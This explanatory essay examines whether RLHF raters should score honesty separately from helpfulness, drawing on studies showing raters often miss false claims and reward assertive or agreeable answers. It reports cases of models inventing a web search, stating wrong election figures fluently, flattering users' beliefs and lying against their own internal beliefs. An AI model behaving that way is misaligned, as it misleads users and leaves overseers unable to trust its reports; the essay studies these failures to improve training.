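# Rating honesty separately from helpfulness in human preference data, and whether raters can judge what is true

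## How human ratings train a model, and why honesty might need its own rating

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model first learns to predict which words come next in a large body of text, which makes it fluent but does not make it a good assistant. Nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer that a computer could optimise, so developers pay people, called raters, to judge the model's answers and use those judgements instead.

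Raters usually make a broad judgment about which of two answers is better. One proposal is to have them give each answer separate ratings for helpfulness (how well it serves the request) and honesty (whether it is truthful). Whether the honesty rating is worth collecting depends on whether it would measure truth or only what raters find believable.

### From a rater's choice to a reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the method starts with comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good answer themselves. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater reads both and picks one. Many thousands of these picks make up the preference data.

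The developer uses the data to train a second model, called the preference model or reward model. It takes in a request and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts it until the answers raters picked tend to score higher than those they passed over. Then the original language model writes new answers, the preference model scores each one, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters don't need to read these new answers, because the preference model stands in for them.

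A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. P depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training starts with the raters' recorded picks and looks for the scores that make those picks as probable as possible.

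Suppose answer A is smooth but contains a false claim, answer B is clumsy but contains none, and 73 raters in 100 pick A. The preference model fits the data best if it scores A one point above B, and the language model then earns more reward for writing like A. The score predicts which answer a rater will choose, so correctness (whether the claims in an answer are true) affects the score only as far as it affected the raters' choices. Lambert adds that the chosen answer need not be correct, because it only has to beat the alternative and sometimes both answers are wrong.

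### One question for two qualities

The best-documented example of combining honesty and helpfulness in a single question comes from the AI company Anthropic. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) set the company's researchers the goal of making an assistant helpful, honest and harmless. A year later, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected large, separate datasets of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. They included honesty in the helpfulness question, which asked raters to choose the "more helpful and honest" response.

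In each session, the rater typed their own request, saw two answers, and marked a preference on a scale from strongly A to strongly B. The conversation then continued from the chosen answer, typically for about four comparisons. The helpfulness data came to roughly 118,000 comparisons. Bai and colleagues dropped those with the weakest available preference and treated each of the rest as a plain vote for A or B, so the preference model received one bit that combined whatever the rater had thought about helpfulness and honesty.

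Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. In a linked page of longer instructions, they asked raters to fact-check specific claims and warned that the assistant had no internet access and often invented websites. Their examples of answers that deserved no reward included an exact air fare that the assistant could not have known, and advice on introducing a dog to a cat in which the assistant claimed to have a son and a farm full of pets.

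Bai and colleagues did not expect raters to do much fact-checking, and they saw raters often prefer answers containing web links that did not work. Anyone can click on a link, so the raters probably lacked effort rather than knowledge. Their pay gave them little reason to check, since about 80% of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who are paid by the task and not by the hour. Askell and colleagues had already noted that such workers have an implicit incentive to finish quickly. Bai and colleagues also selected their regular raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, guessing that people who wrote well would judge well, and did not filter them on the quality of their choices.

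When the researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor, though they suspect the sample was unrepresentative, since the preference model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. Because raters answered a merged question with one overall choice, we can't tell whether a disagreement was about a false claim or about tone or length.

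The merged question probably did some good. After RLHF, the larger models were more accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Bai and colleagues presume that the wording of the instructions helped, but they also saw plenty of room for improvement.

### The election pair

To check what the preference model had learned, Bai and colleagues ran it on pairs of answers that Askell and colleagues had written by hand, about fifty pairs each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous category. The researchers had decided in advance which answer in each pair was better, and the largest preference model matched their choice 86% of the time. It was confidently wrong on three pairs, all of them failures of honesty. In each, it scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance.

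The worst of the three concerns a request for help in understanding how the US presidential election works. The better answer is an abstention, in which the model says it does not know, apologises and suggests that the user try Google. In the worse answer, the model opens cheerfully, claims to have just run a Google search, names the government site usa.gov as its source, and explains the Electoral College in two paragraphs. Several of its statements are true, including that Washington, D.C. has three electors and that the winner takes all the electoral votes in 48 states. The errors are in the numbers, which don't match those on the government's own page, *Electoral College*.

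| Point | The fluent answer | The government's page |
|---|---|---|
| Electors for each state | As many as its members of the House | As many as its members of the House and Senate together |
| Electors in all | 270 | 538 |
| Electors needed to win | At least 250, or nearly all of them | At least 270, or more than half of them |

The answer then wrongly concludes from the false threshold that the need for near-unanimity explains why American politics so often ends in gridlock. The rest closely follows the wording of the government's page. A rater who remembers that the House has 435 members could work out that 270 electors is impossible, but one who half-remembers the number 270 from election night might find it reassuring.

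The preference model strongly preferred the fluent answer. It is unclear how much this proves, since three pairs out of some two hundred are too few to show how often this happens. People wrote both answers, whereas the preference model had trained only on text from language models, and Bai and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar material may explain the mistake. They also do not report any rater's judgment of the pair, so the example shows a mistake by the preference model, and we can only infer that raters would have made it too.

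The "better" answer has a problem too, because a model that has the facts about the Electoral College is being dishonest if it says it doesn't know. Askell and colleagues concede that whether an answer is honest depends on what the system giving it knows, and that their test pairs don't take this into account. The election pair does clearly contrast an answer that contains nothing false but is almost useless with one that looks very useful but is wrong.

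Bai and colleagues found a milder case in their own model's output. When asked where the word "gaol" comes from, the model gave a plausible history with slightly garbled Old French and Medieval Latin forms. They thought most readers would need a reference book to notice the errors. They concluded that once errors become subtle enough, raters stop penalising them properly, and the training no longer rewards what its designers intended.

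They gave a similar reason for not making honesty a target of its own. They called honesty a crucial goal, but believed that methods other than pure human feedback might train it more efficiently and effectively, since many sources of truth do not depend on human judgement. Askell and colleagues had also argued that honesty is more objective than helpfulness or harmlessness, so more of the training could be done without people, for instance by using a search engine to improve accuracy.

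### What a second question could add

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) later studied what raters' picks reward in the helpfulness data Anthropic released. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they took 15,000 of the pairs and used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's pick from those features. It was right 71.3% of the time on pairs it had not seen, about as good as Anthropic's own large preference model. Other things being equal, truthfulness raised an answer's chances, and so did agreement with the user's beliefs. Agreement was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points. In this dataset the user and the rater were the same person, so an answer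 that matched the user's beliefs also matched the rater's.

A newer analysis makes the problem look narrower. Agreeing with a user is no fault when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In 18,060 comparisons from the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, and 14.7 points for contested moral claims. Raters therefore favored agreement even on some claims that were not clearly right, but the data do not support the simple explanation that people just reward flattery.

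These results suggest that a merged choice carries some information about truth, along with much else. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports a similar result for overall quality scores, which under-represented factual errors. It also found that raters preferred more assertive answers.

Rating honesty and helpfulness separately would record information that a single question loses. In the election pair, a rater who knows that there are 538 electors but is asked only one question has to choose between a useless answer and a false one, and the vote does not show whether they noticed the false number. One rater may treat a false number as disqualifying and another may treat it as a blemish on an otherwise good explanation, so the preference model learns some average of the two that nobody chose. With two ratings, a rater could mark the fluent answer high for helpfulness and low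 for honesty. The developer could then decide how heavily to penalize falsehoods, and could pick out the pairs on which the two ratings conflict.

A separate question might also change what raters do. Someone asked to judge honesty alone may be more likely to click on the link. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer some indirect support. In a different dataset, designed to study diverse values among raters in five countries, the gap in favour of agreeable answers was smaller, at 1.5 points, and they attribute the difference partly to what each project asked raters to judge. The projects also had different raters and conversations, so the wording of the question can explain only part of the difference, and possibly a small part.

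A separate honesty question doesn't help a rater who doesn't know how many electors there are, because the same person is judging the same two texts with no new facts. The fluent answer is specific and cites a government website, so the rater could easily score it high for honesty too. The developer would then have two ratings that agree and are both wrong. The honesty rating would have become an approval signal, measuring whether the answer convinced the rater even though the question asked about honesty.

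The developer also can't count on such raters to say that they don't know. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions without holding a real opinion, make up preferences on the spot, and read identical questions in different ways. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Their evidence concerns values, where there may be no fact to get right, but a rater who doesn't know a fact, such as the number of electors, is in much the same position and still has to give a score.

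## Choosing what the honesty rating asks

A developer who adds an honesty rating has to tell raters what "honest" means. It can mean at least four things: the answer's claims are true, its sources support it, it sounds as sure as it should, or the model tells the truth about what it did and believes. Raters need different knowledge to judge each of these, and the definition can change which answer they rate as more honest.

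### Four meanings of honesty

The simplest meaning of honesty here is correctness. To judge it, a rater has to know the facts or look them up, because the text alone rarely reveals a false claim unless the answer contradicts itself or gets its own arithmetic wrong. For example, a rater couldn't learn that there are 538 electors by rereading the fluent election answer.

Groundedness is whether an answer's claims are supported by the sources it cites or the user supplied. To judge it, a rater needs the source but often doesn't need to know the subject. When a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary, the source is already on the screen, but the rater has to open any web page that the answer cites. A grounded answer can still be false if it faithfully summarizes a mistaken article, and a true fact is ungrounded if the model adds it from memory.

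Honesty can also mean expressing the right amount of doubt. Askell and colleagues want an assistant to be calibrated, so that it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A single answer can't show this, because a calibrated model that says it is 80% sure should still be wrong one time in five. A rater would need to check perhaps a hundred similar claims. From one answer, a rater can judge only whether the tone fits how settled the matter is, which requires knowing how settled it is.

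A hedged answer is not always honest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, one of its first assistant models. OpenAI gave raters the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. It told them that an answer of "not totally clear" would mislead the user, and that the model should reject the premise that she went to jail.

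The remaining meaning of honesty concerns what the model says about its own actions and beliefs. A rater who knows what the system can do can often judge claims about actions easily. The assistant that Bai and colleagues trained had no internet access, so a rater who remembered this could reject a claim to have run a Google search without knowing anything about elections. If the assistant does have a search tool, the rater needs a log of what it did to check such a claim.

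Raters can't see what a model believes. Suppose two models both write that there are 270 electors. One has the number wrong, while the other represents the right number internally but writes 270 because the user seems to expect it. Only the second model lied, but the texts are identical, so a rater has no basis for scoring them differently. Ouyang and colleagues could not measure honesty by comparing what their model wrote with its "belief", because they had no way to infer that belief, so they measured whether its statements about the world were true.

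Researchers can better infer what a model believes by questioning it more than once. In the MASK benchmark (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues ask a model about a fact in neutral terms and treat the reply as its belief. They also put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else, and count a lie if that statement contradicts the belief. They score accuracy separately, by whether the belief matches the facts. They found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so neither score can replace the other. A rater who sees only one answer has no second statement to compare it with.

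### The wording in practice

Askell and colleagues define honesty very broadly. Their definition includes accuracy, calibration, and honesty about the assistant's abilities, knowledge, and internal state, as far as it has access to that state. They add that a model shouldn't just imitate what people would expect from a humble, honest expert. Raters can't enforce that condition, because a perfect imitation would read the same as an honest answer. In practice, their raters chose the "most helpful and honest" of two answers, so the data doesn't record any of these distinctions.

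Ouyang and colleagues measured only the aspects of honesty they could check. To test groundedness, they had raters mark whether the model made anything up on tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the user's text. InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. The researchers used TruthfulQA to test correctness, and acknowledge that the two tests capture only a small part of truthfulness.

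They also changed how raters should weigh truth against helpfulness. For the preference model's training data, they put helpfulness first, because any other order would have required difficult design decisions that they left for later. In the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

As an exception, the evaluation instructions tell raters to still prefer the more helpful answer if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, and the task isn't high-stakes like medical or legal advice. Two careful raters could apply this to the election pair and disagree. The fluent answer is far more helpful, and explaining an election probably isn't high-stakes, so the choice depends on whether the wrong numbers make the answer only slightly less truthful. A rater who noticed only one of the errors might decide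 that the difference is slight.

A form with separate scores can still mix honesty with helpfulness. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, for which about 200 people in the US scored some 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To be correct, an answer had to contain no mistakes or invented facts and also cover everything the request called for. In one of the worked examples for raters, the user pastes in a passage about blue light and asks for a two-sentence summary, and the model copies out the first sentence. Everything in that answer comes from the passage, but it gets 1 for correctness, presumably because it leaves out so much.

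A developer can't tell from a correctness score of 1 whether an answer is false or incomplete. The wording also creates some overlap with helpfulness, since an omission can lower both scores. The two scores had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

In UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, the language model GPT-4 scored answers separately for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. The dataset's creators tie honesty to uncertainty, saying that models should "know what they (don't) know and express uncertainty towards the given problem". Like a human rater, GPT-4 reads the text of an answer and can't see what the model that wrote it represents as true. Wang and colleagues were reluctant to trust such ratings because GPT-4's biases as a judge were unclear and nobody had checked its scores against human ones.

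*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from factual correctness more sharply in its scoring instructions for language models acting as judges. The honesty judge scores sincerity about capabilities, sources and limitations from 0 to 4, and ignores factual correctness, which a truthfulness judge scores. A made-up action or piece of evidence caps an answer's honesty score at 0.9, and a false core claim caps its truthfulness score at the same level. These caps prevent many true sentences from offsetting a falsehood.

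Sprejer and colleagues then used the scores of ten such judges to predict ratings from people simulated by a language model, among them a professor, a parent and a child. Truthfulness was consistently among the most important predictors and honesty among the three least important. Overall approval may therefore carry little information about whether a model is open about its limits, which would be a reason to ask about that separately. The evidence is thin, because no human rated anything for the experiment and the measure of importance reflects how statistically certain each effect was, not how large.

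### The election pair under each meaning

These definitions lead to different winners in the election pair. People wrote both answers, but some of the questions are about the model that produced an answer. For those questions, the table assumes a model without internet access.

| What raters judge | The abstention | The fluent answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, counting false claims only | No false claims about elections | Three false numbers and a false conclusion | Abstention |
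| Correctness as Wang and colleagues define it | 0, for not attempting the task | 1 or 2, for mixing true and false | Fluent answer |
| Groundedness | No sourced claims to check | Some claims match the government's page and others don't | Depends on how the form treats an answer with nothing to check |
| Fitting uncertainty | Right if the model doesn't know, too timid if it does | As sure of its false claims as of its true ones | Abstention, if the model doesn't know |
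| Truthful report of actions | Claims none | Claims a search that never happened | Abstention |
| Truthful report of beliefs | A lie if the model has the facts | Sincere about the numbers if the model believes them | The text can't show it |

The second row is the worrying one, because a developer who trained on that correctness score would push the model towards the fluent answer while believing that the score protected against falsehood.

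Suppose someone corrects the numbers and the conclusion in the fluent answer but leaves in the false claim of a Google search. Its correctness is now excellent, but the rule from Sprejer and colleagues still limits its honesty rating to 0.9 out of 4. Some developers would find that too harsh for a good explanation with one trivial false claim. Others would say that a user who believes the search happened will trust the next answer too much.

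A rater who knows nothing about electors could catch only the invented search. That makes the question about actions the easiest to answer well, but it's narrow, because a model could learn to stop inventing searches and keep giving false numbers.

### How an instruction to be honest changes the writing

A rater who scores the expression of uncertainty must rely largely on how the answer sounds, and a model can change how its answers sound without knowing anything more. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) came across some evidence of this while studying why "rather than" has become so common in research papers on language technology (*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*).

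They used the fact that UltraFeedback's creators had given each model a randomly chosen principle before it wrote an answer, such as to be helpful, to be honest, or to state how confident it was. Because chance decided which principle went with each of the roughly 256,000 answers, a difference in phrasing between answers written under different principles is an effect of the principle.

Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds that an answer contained "rather than" by 15% and "not X but Y" by 34%. It lowered the odds of the more emphatic "not only X but Y" by 32%. If 10 in 100 answers contained "not X but Y" under the helpfulness instruction, about 13 in 100 would under the honesty instruction. An instruction to state a confidence level did not raise the odds of any of these phrases. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that mentioning a stronger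 claim and then rejecting it is an easy way to make a text look calibrated.

Raters may favor answers that contain "rather than". In two datasets with human ratings, an answer's odds of being chosen were 37% and 24% higher if it contained the phrase, after adjusting for length. The analysis adjusted for nothing else, so those answers may have been better in other ways.

The honesty instruction had a small effect on the use of "rather than". The models date from 2023 and were given the instruction when they wrote their answers, so training on an honesty rating might have a different effect. The analysis covers only phrasing, so the answers may also have become more accurate. Still, the word "honest" was enough to change the style, and a rater could easily mistake that style for care with the facts.

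One remedy is to replace the word "honest" with narrower questions, as Ouyang and colleagues did for harm. They first had raters mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. They switched to specific questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content. For honesty, a developer could ask whether any claim is false, whether the cited page supports the answer, whether the answer sounds surer than the evidence allows, and whether it describes the model as having done something it can't do. But raters would then spend longer on every answer.

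### Laying out the form

Raters can compare two answers or score each one on its own. For honesty, this choice matters most when both answers are false, because a rater who gives separate scores can mark both low.

One weakness of scores is that people use scales differently. Sprejer and colleagues tested the effect of this by distorting the scores of some simulated raters. Some scored consistently too high or too low, and others avoided the extremes, using only 2 to 8 on a scale of 0 to 10. The judges' scores explained about 57% of the variation in the raters' scores before the distortion, but less than 40% when half the raters were distorted. Comparisons avoid part of the problem, because a generous rater is usually generous to both answers.

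The choice between scores and comparisons also affects how much work raters do. Wang and colleagues preferred scores because the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. For example, nine answers need nine scores but allow 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues instead had raters rank four to nine answers at a time and derived all the comparisons from each ranking.

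Their raters also scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions, including one about made-up information. The preference model trained on the rankings, so the answer to that question had no direct effect on the reward. A developer who wants honesty ratings to affect the reward directly also has to use them in training.

A reasonable compromise is to have raters compare answers for helpfulness but score each answer for honesty, since whether a claim is false doesn't depend on the answer next to it. Each score level would have a written description.

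The developer must also decide whether the same person should rate both honesty and helpfulness. Using one rater saves time, because they read each answer only once, but it risks the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of an answer influences their rating on every criterion. A second person rating honesty won't have already rated helpfulness, and the developer can choose someone who knows the subject. They will still read the same smooth prose, though, so some of the halo effect will probably remain.

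Having different people rate helpfulness and honesty also adds noise. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If one person scores an answer high for helpfulness and another scores it low for honesty, the gap may be due more to differences between the two people than to the answer.

When one person rates both honesty and helpfulness, the order may matter. Ouyang and colleagues put overall quality above the yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues listed helpfulness before correctness, so a rater working down the page reaches a general verdict before considering whether anything is false. Sprejer and colleagues cite Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), who found that changing the order of the criteria shifted the scores that language models gave, though people may not behave the same way. A developer can easily test this by randomising the order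 and comparing the average honesty score when that question comes first with the average when it comes second.

Some raters won't know the answer, and the form can let them say so. Wang and colleagues defined five levels of correctness, but none of them means that the rater doesn't know. Even the middle level means that the answer mixes correct and incorrect information. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties, but a tie might mean that two answers are equally good or that the rater couldn't tell, and they dropped ties before training the preference model.

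A "cannot judge" option separates those cases, and the developer can send the answers marked that way to an expert. It's safest to leave them out of the honesty data until the expert replies. Counting "cannot judge" as a low score would teach the model to avoid specialised subjects, and counting it as a pass would teach the model that obscure claims aren't penalised.

Raters in a hurry could use the option to avoid checking anything, and if the developer never follows up, the honesty data will overrepresent claims that are easy to judge. It also doesn't help with raters who are confident but wrong.

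## How often raters catch false claims

When a rater confidently accepts a false claim, the model gets a reward for honesty. To measure how often this happens, researchers compare raters' verdicts with gold labels, which are verdicts reliable enough to check raters against, such as a known answer or a trained fact-checker's judgement. The most important result for an honesty rating is the rater false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters judge to be correct.

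### Raters against gold labels

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested raters on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Three people trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers then recruited 475 raters through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, choosing them for general competence rather than fact-checking skill. The raters could search the web and spent about 2.4 minutes on each sentence.

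Individual raters matched the gold label 75.1% of the time. Several people rated each sentence, and their majority verdict matched the label 80.6% of the time. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, who had practised by then, individual accuracy rose to 82.7%. Some of that rise may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

These raters had an easier job than people who compare whole answers. They judged one sentence at a time on one criterion, earned an hourly rate, and had instructions to put quality before quantity.

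An accuracy score also combines two mistakes, passing a false sentence and rejecting a true one. If 80 sentences in 100 are true, a rater who approves everything scores 80% without catching any of the false ones. A developer can therefore infer little about the rater false positive rate from a score of 75% or 80%.

Raters also reject true claims. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers rechecked 108 errors that crowdworkers had marked in texts that models generated from data, and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, even though the crowdworkers had passed a qualification task. A model trained on such marks would lose reward for true statements as well as false ones.

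The Gemini answers date from late 2023 and early 2024, so the models are now old. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied answers from 53 models available between April and July 2025. Their data came from LMArena, a website where members of the public see two models' answers to their question and vote for the one they prefer. The researchers selected maths questions with a definite answer and had two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each response was correct. They kept the 2,143 pairs on which the two judges agreed.

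In 23% of those pairs, or roughly 490, one answer was right and the other wrong. Users picked the right one 74% of the time. Some of their mistakes were on problems with complex formulas or precise calculations, such as discount rates, taxes and square roots.

This is a rougher test than the one at Google. The two AI judges could both be wrong about an answer, and LMArena asks users which answer they prefer, so a few may have knowingly chosen a wrong answer with a better explanation. Still, maths should be relatively easy for raters to judge, since they can check many of these answers with a calculator.

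### What raters missed in 2023

An older experiment gives a better idea of how many errors get past raters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models had written most of them and people had written the rest. One group of Prolific raters marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error:

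- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claims or offers that go beyond what a chatbot can do
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- the wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresentation of information in the request
- self-contradiction

A different group scored the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Because the groups were separate, the list of errors could not influence the overall scores.

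Raters agreed closely about refusals, with a score of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score for factual errors was 0.64, the lowest of the ten error types. Hosking and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, since a factual error takes more work to find than a refusal. Even high agreement would not have shown that the raters were right, because raters who don't check a false claim can all agree that nothing is wrong with it.

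The researchers then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusal had the largest effect, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. This could mean that people mind false claims less than refusals, or that the people scoring overall quality didn't notice the false claims.

The first experiment had no gold labels that could separate these explanations, so Hosking and colleagues ran another. They generated 1,500 new answers and varied the tone with instructions that the raters never saw. Separate instructions told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. For each type of error, the researchers also checked 300 examples themselves. They excluded refusals, because the cautious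 instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

The table shows how many answers the raters and the researchers marked as containing a factual error. The last column gives the largest share of errors the raters could have caught, assuming every answer they marked was wrong and the researchers' sample was typical.

| Hidden instruction | Marked by raters | Marked by researchers | Most that raters could have caught |
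|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

With no special instruction, the rater false positive rate was therefore at least 79%, and for assertive answers it was at least 91%. The raters' figures are majority verdicts, so a single rater may have noticed an error and been outvoted, but a developer who combined ratings the same way would also have lost that information.

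These raters would have looked quite good on accuracy alone. Errors appeared in 20.3% of answers and the raters marked errors in 4.3%, so they judged between 75% and 84% of all answers correctly, depending on how many of the answers they marked contained errors. The raters in the Gemini test had about the same accuracy. The two experiments used different material, so the Gemini raters may well have caught a larger share of the errors, but their accuracy doesn't rule out a high false positive rate.

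### Misleading style

In the tone experiment, the raters' marks moved in the wrong direction. Compared with answers written under no special instruction, raters reported more factual errors in cautious answers, where the researchers found fewer, and fewer in assertive answers, where the researchers found more. A developer who used the raters' marks as an honesty rating would have rewarded assertive answers, which contained the most false claims.

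Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. This probably explains why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but it makes the raters' low scores harder to defend, because those answers contained fewer claims to object to.

The exact figures from the researchers' checks are uncertain. If the 300 examples were split evenly across five kinds of instruction, each kind had 60, or fewer after refusals were removed, so the 12.5% error rate for cautious answers represents about six answers. The researchers also acknowledge that their judgements aren't strictly unbiased. Changing a few of those judgements could shrink or remove the difference in true errors between cautious and ordinary answers, but it could hardly close the gap between researchers and raters on assertive answers, where the researchers found about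 eleven times as many errors.

Complex language seems to have affected raters less than confident language did. Their error rates barely changed with complexity, although the researchers had expected long words and technical terms to make raters more trusting.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68 compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues caution that they can't tell which influences the other, since good answers may simply seem more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, because the models also differed in other ways.

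Another test showed that raters' judgments of factual errors also depend on things unrelated to facts, such as whether an answer fits the request. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues included some pairs in which one answer came from the same model but responded to a different request. A correct recipe for sloe gin is useless to someone who asked for a summary of a news article, but that doesn't make any of its claims false. Raters had instructions to judge factual errors regardless of what the request said.

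Raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all were paying attention. They rightly marked it as less relevant but no worse for repetition or formatting. But they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick opinion of an answer and then expect to find errors in one they dislike. This is the halo effect, and it occurred even though the form had a separate question for each kind of error and asked raters to judge them independently where possible.

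In these experiments, raters rated an answer's facts lower when it was cautious in tone or unhelpful. The abstention in the election pair is cautious and nearly useless to the person asking, so raters might score it lower for honesty even though it contains no false claims about elections.

### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested more directly whether a separate question makes raters notice false claims. They took 40 questions that needed no special expertise and had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each. Some answers were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and some had correct facts but bad spelling or grammar. Each kind came in a long form of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. They checked the answers by hand and edited them where GPT-4 had not followed instructions.

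They then had 377 crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compare the answers in pairs. GPT-4 also compared them, as did 20 people the researchers call experts, who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The raters first made one overall choice, and in a later round they judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that chess organisations use to rank players. An answer gains points when it wins a comparison and loses them when it loses. The gap between two ratings gives the score that A should expect against B, counting a win as 1 and a tie as a half:

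E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where a gap of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%. The table applies it to the published ratings, and each figure is the expected score of the answer without factual errors.

| Comparison | Crowd, overall | Crowd, accuracy only | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct against short with major errors | 55% | 51% | 90% | 91% |
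| Short and correct against long with several minor errors | 41% | 40% | 35% | 72% |
| Correct facts in bad grammar against good grammar with several minor errors, both long | 48% | 47% | 8% | 54% |

GPT-4's judgements changed greatly when it rated accuracy separately. When it made one overall choice, it preferred a long answer with several minor errors to a short correct one, and it treated bad grammar as far worse than false claims. It favoured the correct answer in both cases when it judged accuracy alone. It could apparently tell which answer was more accurate, but gave more weight to length and grammar in its overall choice.

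Asking the crowdworkers about accuracy separately hardly changed their ratings, because they had mostly not noticed the errors. For accuracy, they rated short answers with several major errors at 955 and short correct answers at 963, which means they were almost equally likely to prefer either. They often chose a tie.

The experts did better, rating correct long answers well above long answers with major errors on the overall question (1162 against 892). Their accuracy ratings were similar to their overall ones, so they seem to have considered accuracy even without a separate question about it. But they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. They also qualified as experts by having a degree, so their better results may reflect care or motivation more than subject knowledge.

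Two features of the experiment favoured GPT-4. It had written the errors itself, so it had the knowledge to recognise most of them. It also judged each quality in a separate query, while the human raters answered all three questions on one form. They might have done better on a form that asked only about accuracy. Still, the result rules out the simplest version of the proposal, in which a developer adds an accuracy question to the existing form, keeps the same raters and expects them to catch false claims.

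### Missing time

Raters needed no special knowledge to spot some of the major errors in Wu and Aji's test. One answer recommended coping with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Crowdworkers had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit, yet across the 40 questions they gave answers with major errors almost the same ratings as correct ones. Many probably didn't read the answers closely.

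The data that developers train on also contains careless choices. Yeh, Tao and colleagues ran eight preference models on the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Anthropic released (*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, 2024). For about 26% of the comparisons, at most three of the eight models agreed with the original rater, and for 7% none did. Agreement among preference models doesn't establish what is true, so three people reviewed a sample. Of the cases where these reviewers agreed with all eight models against the original rater, they attributed 64% to plain mistakes.

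In one comparison where every model disagreed with the rater, a user asks what to buy their dog for Christmas. The rater preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a dog bed and toys, even though no one would need to look anything up to see that the second answer was better.

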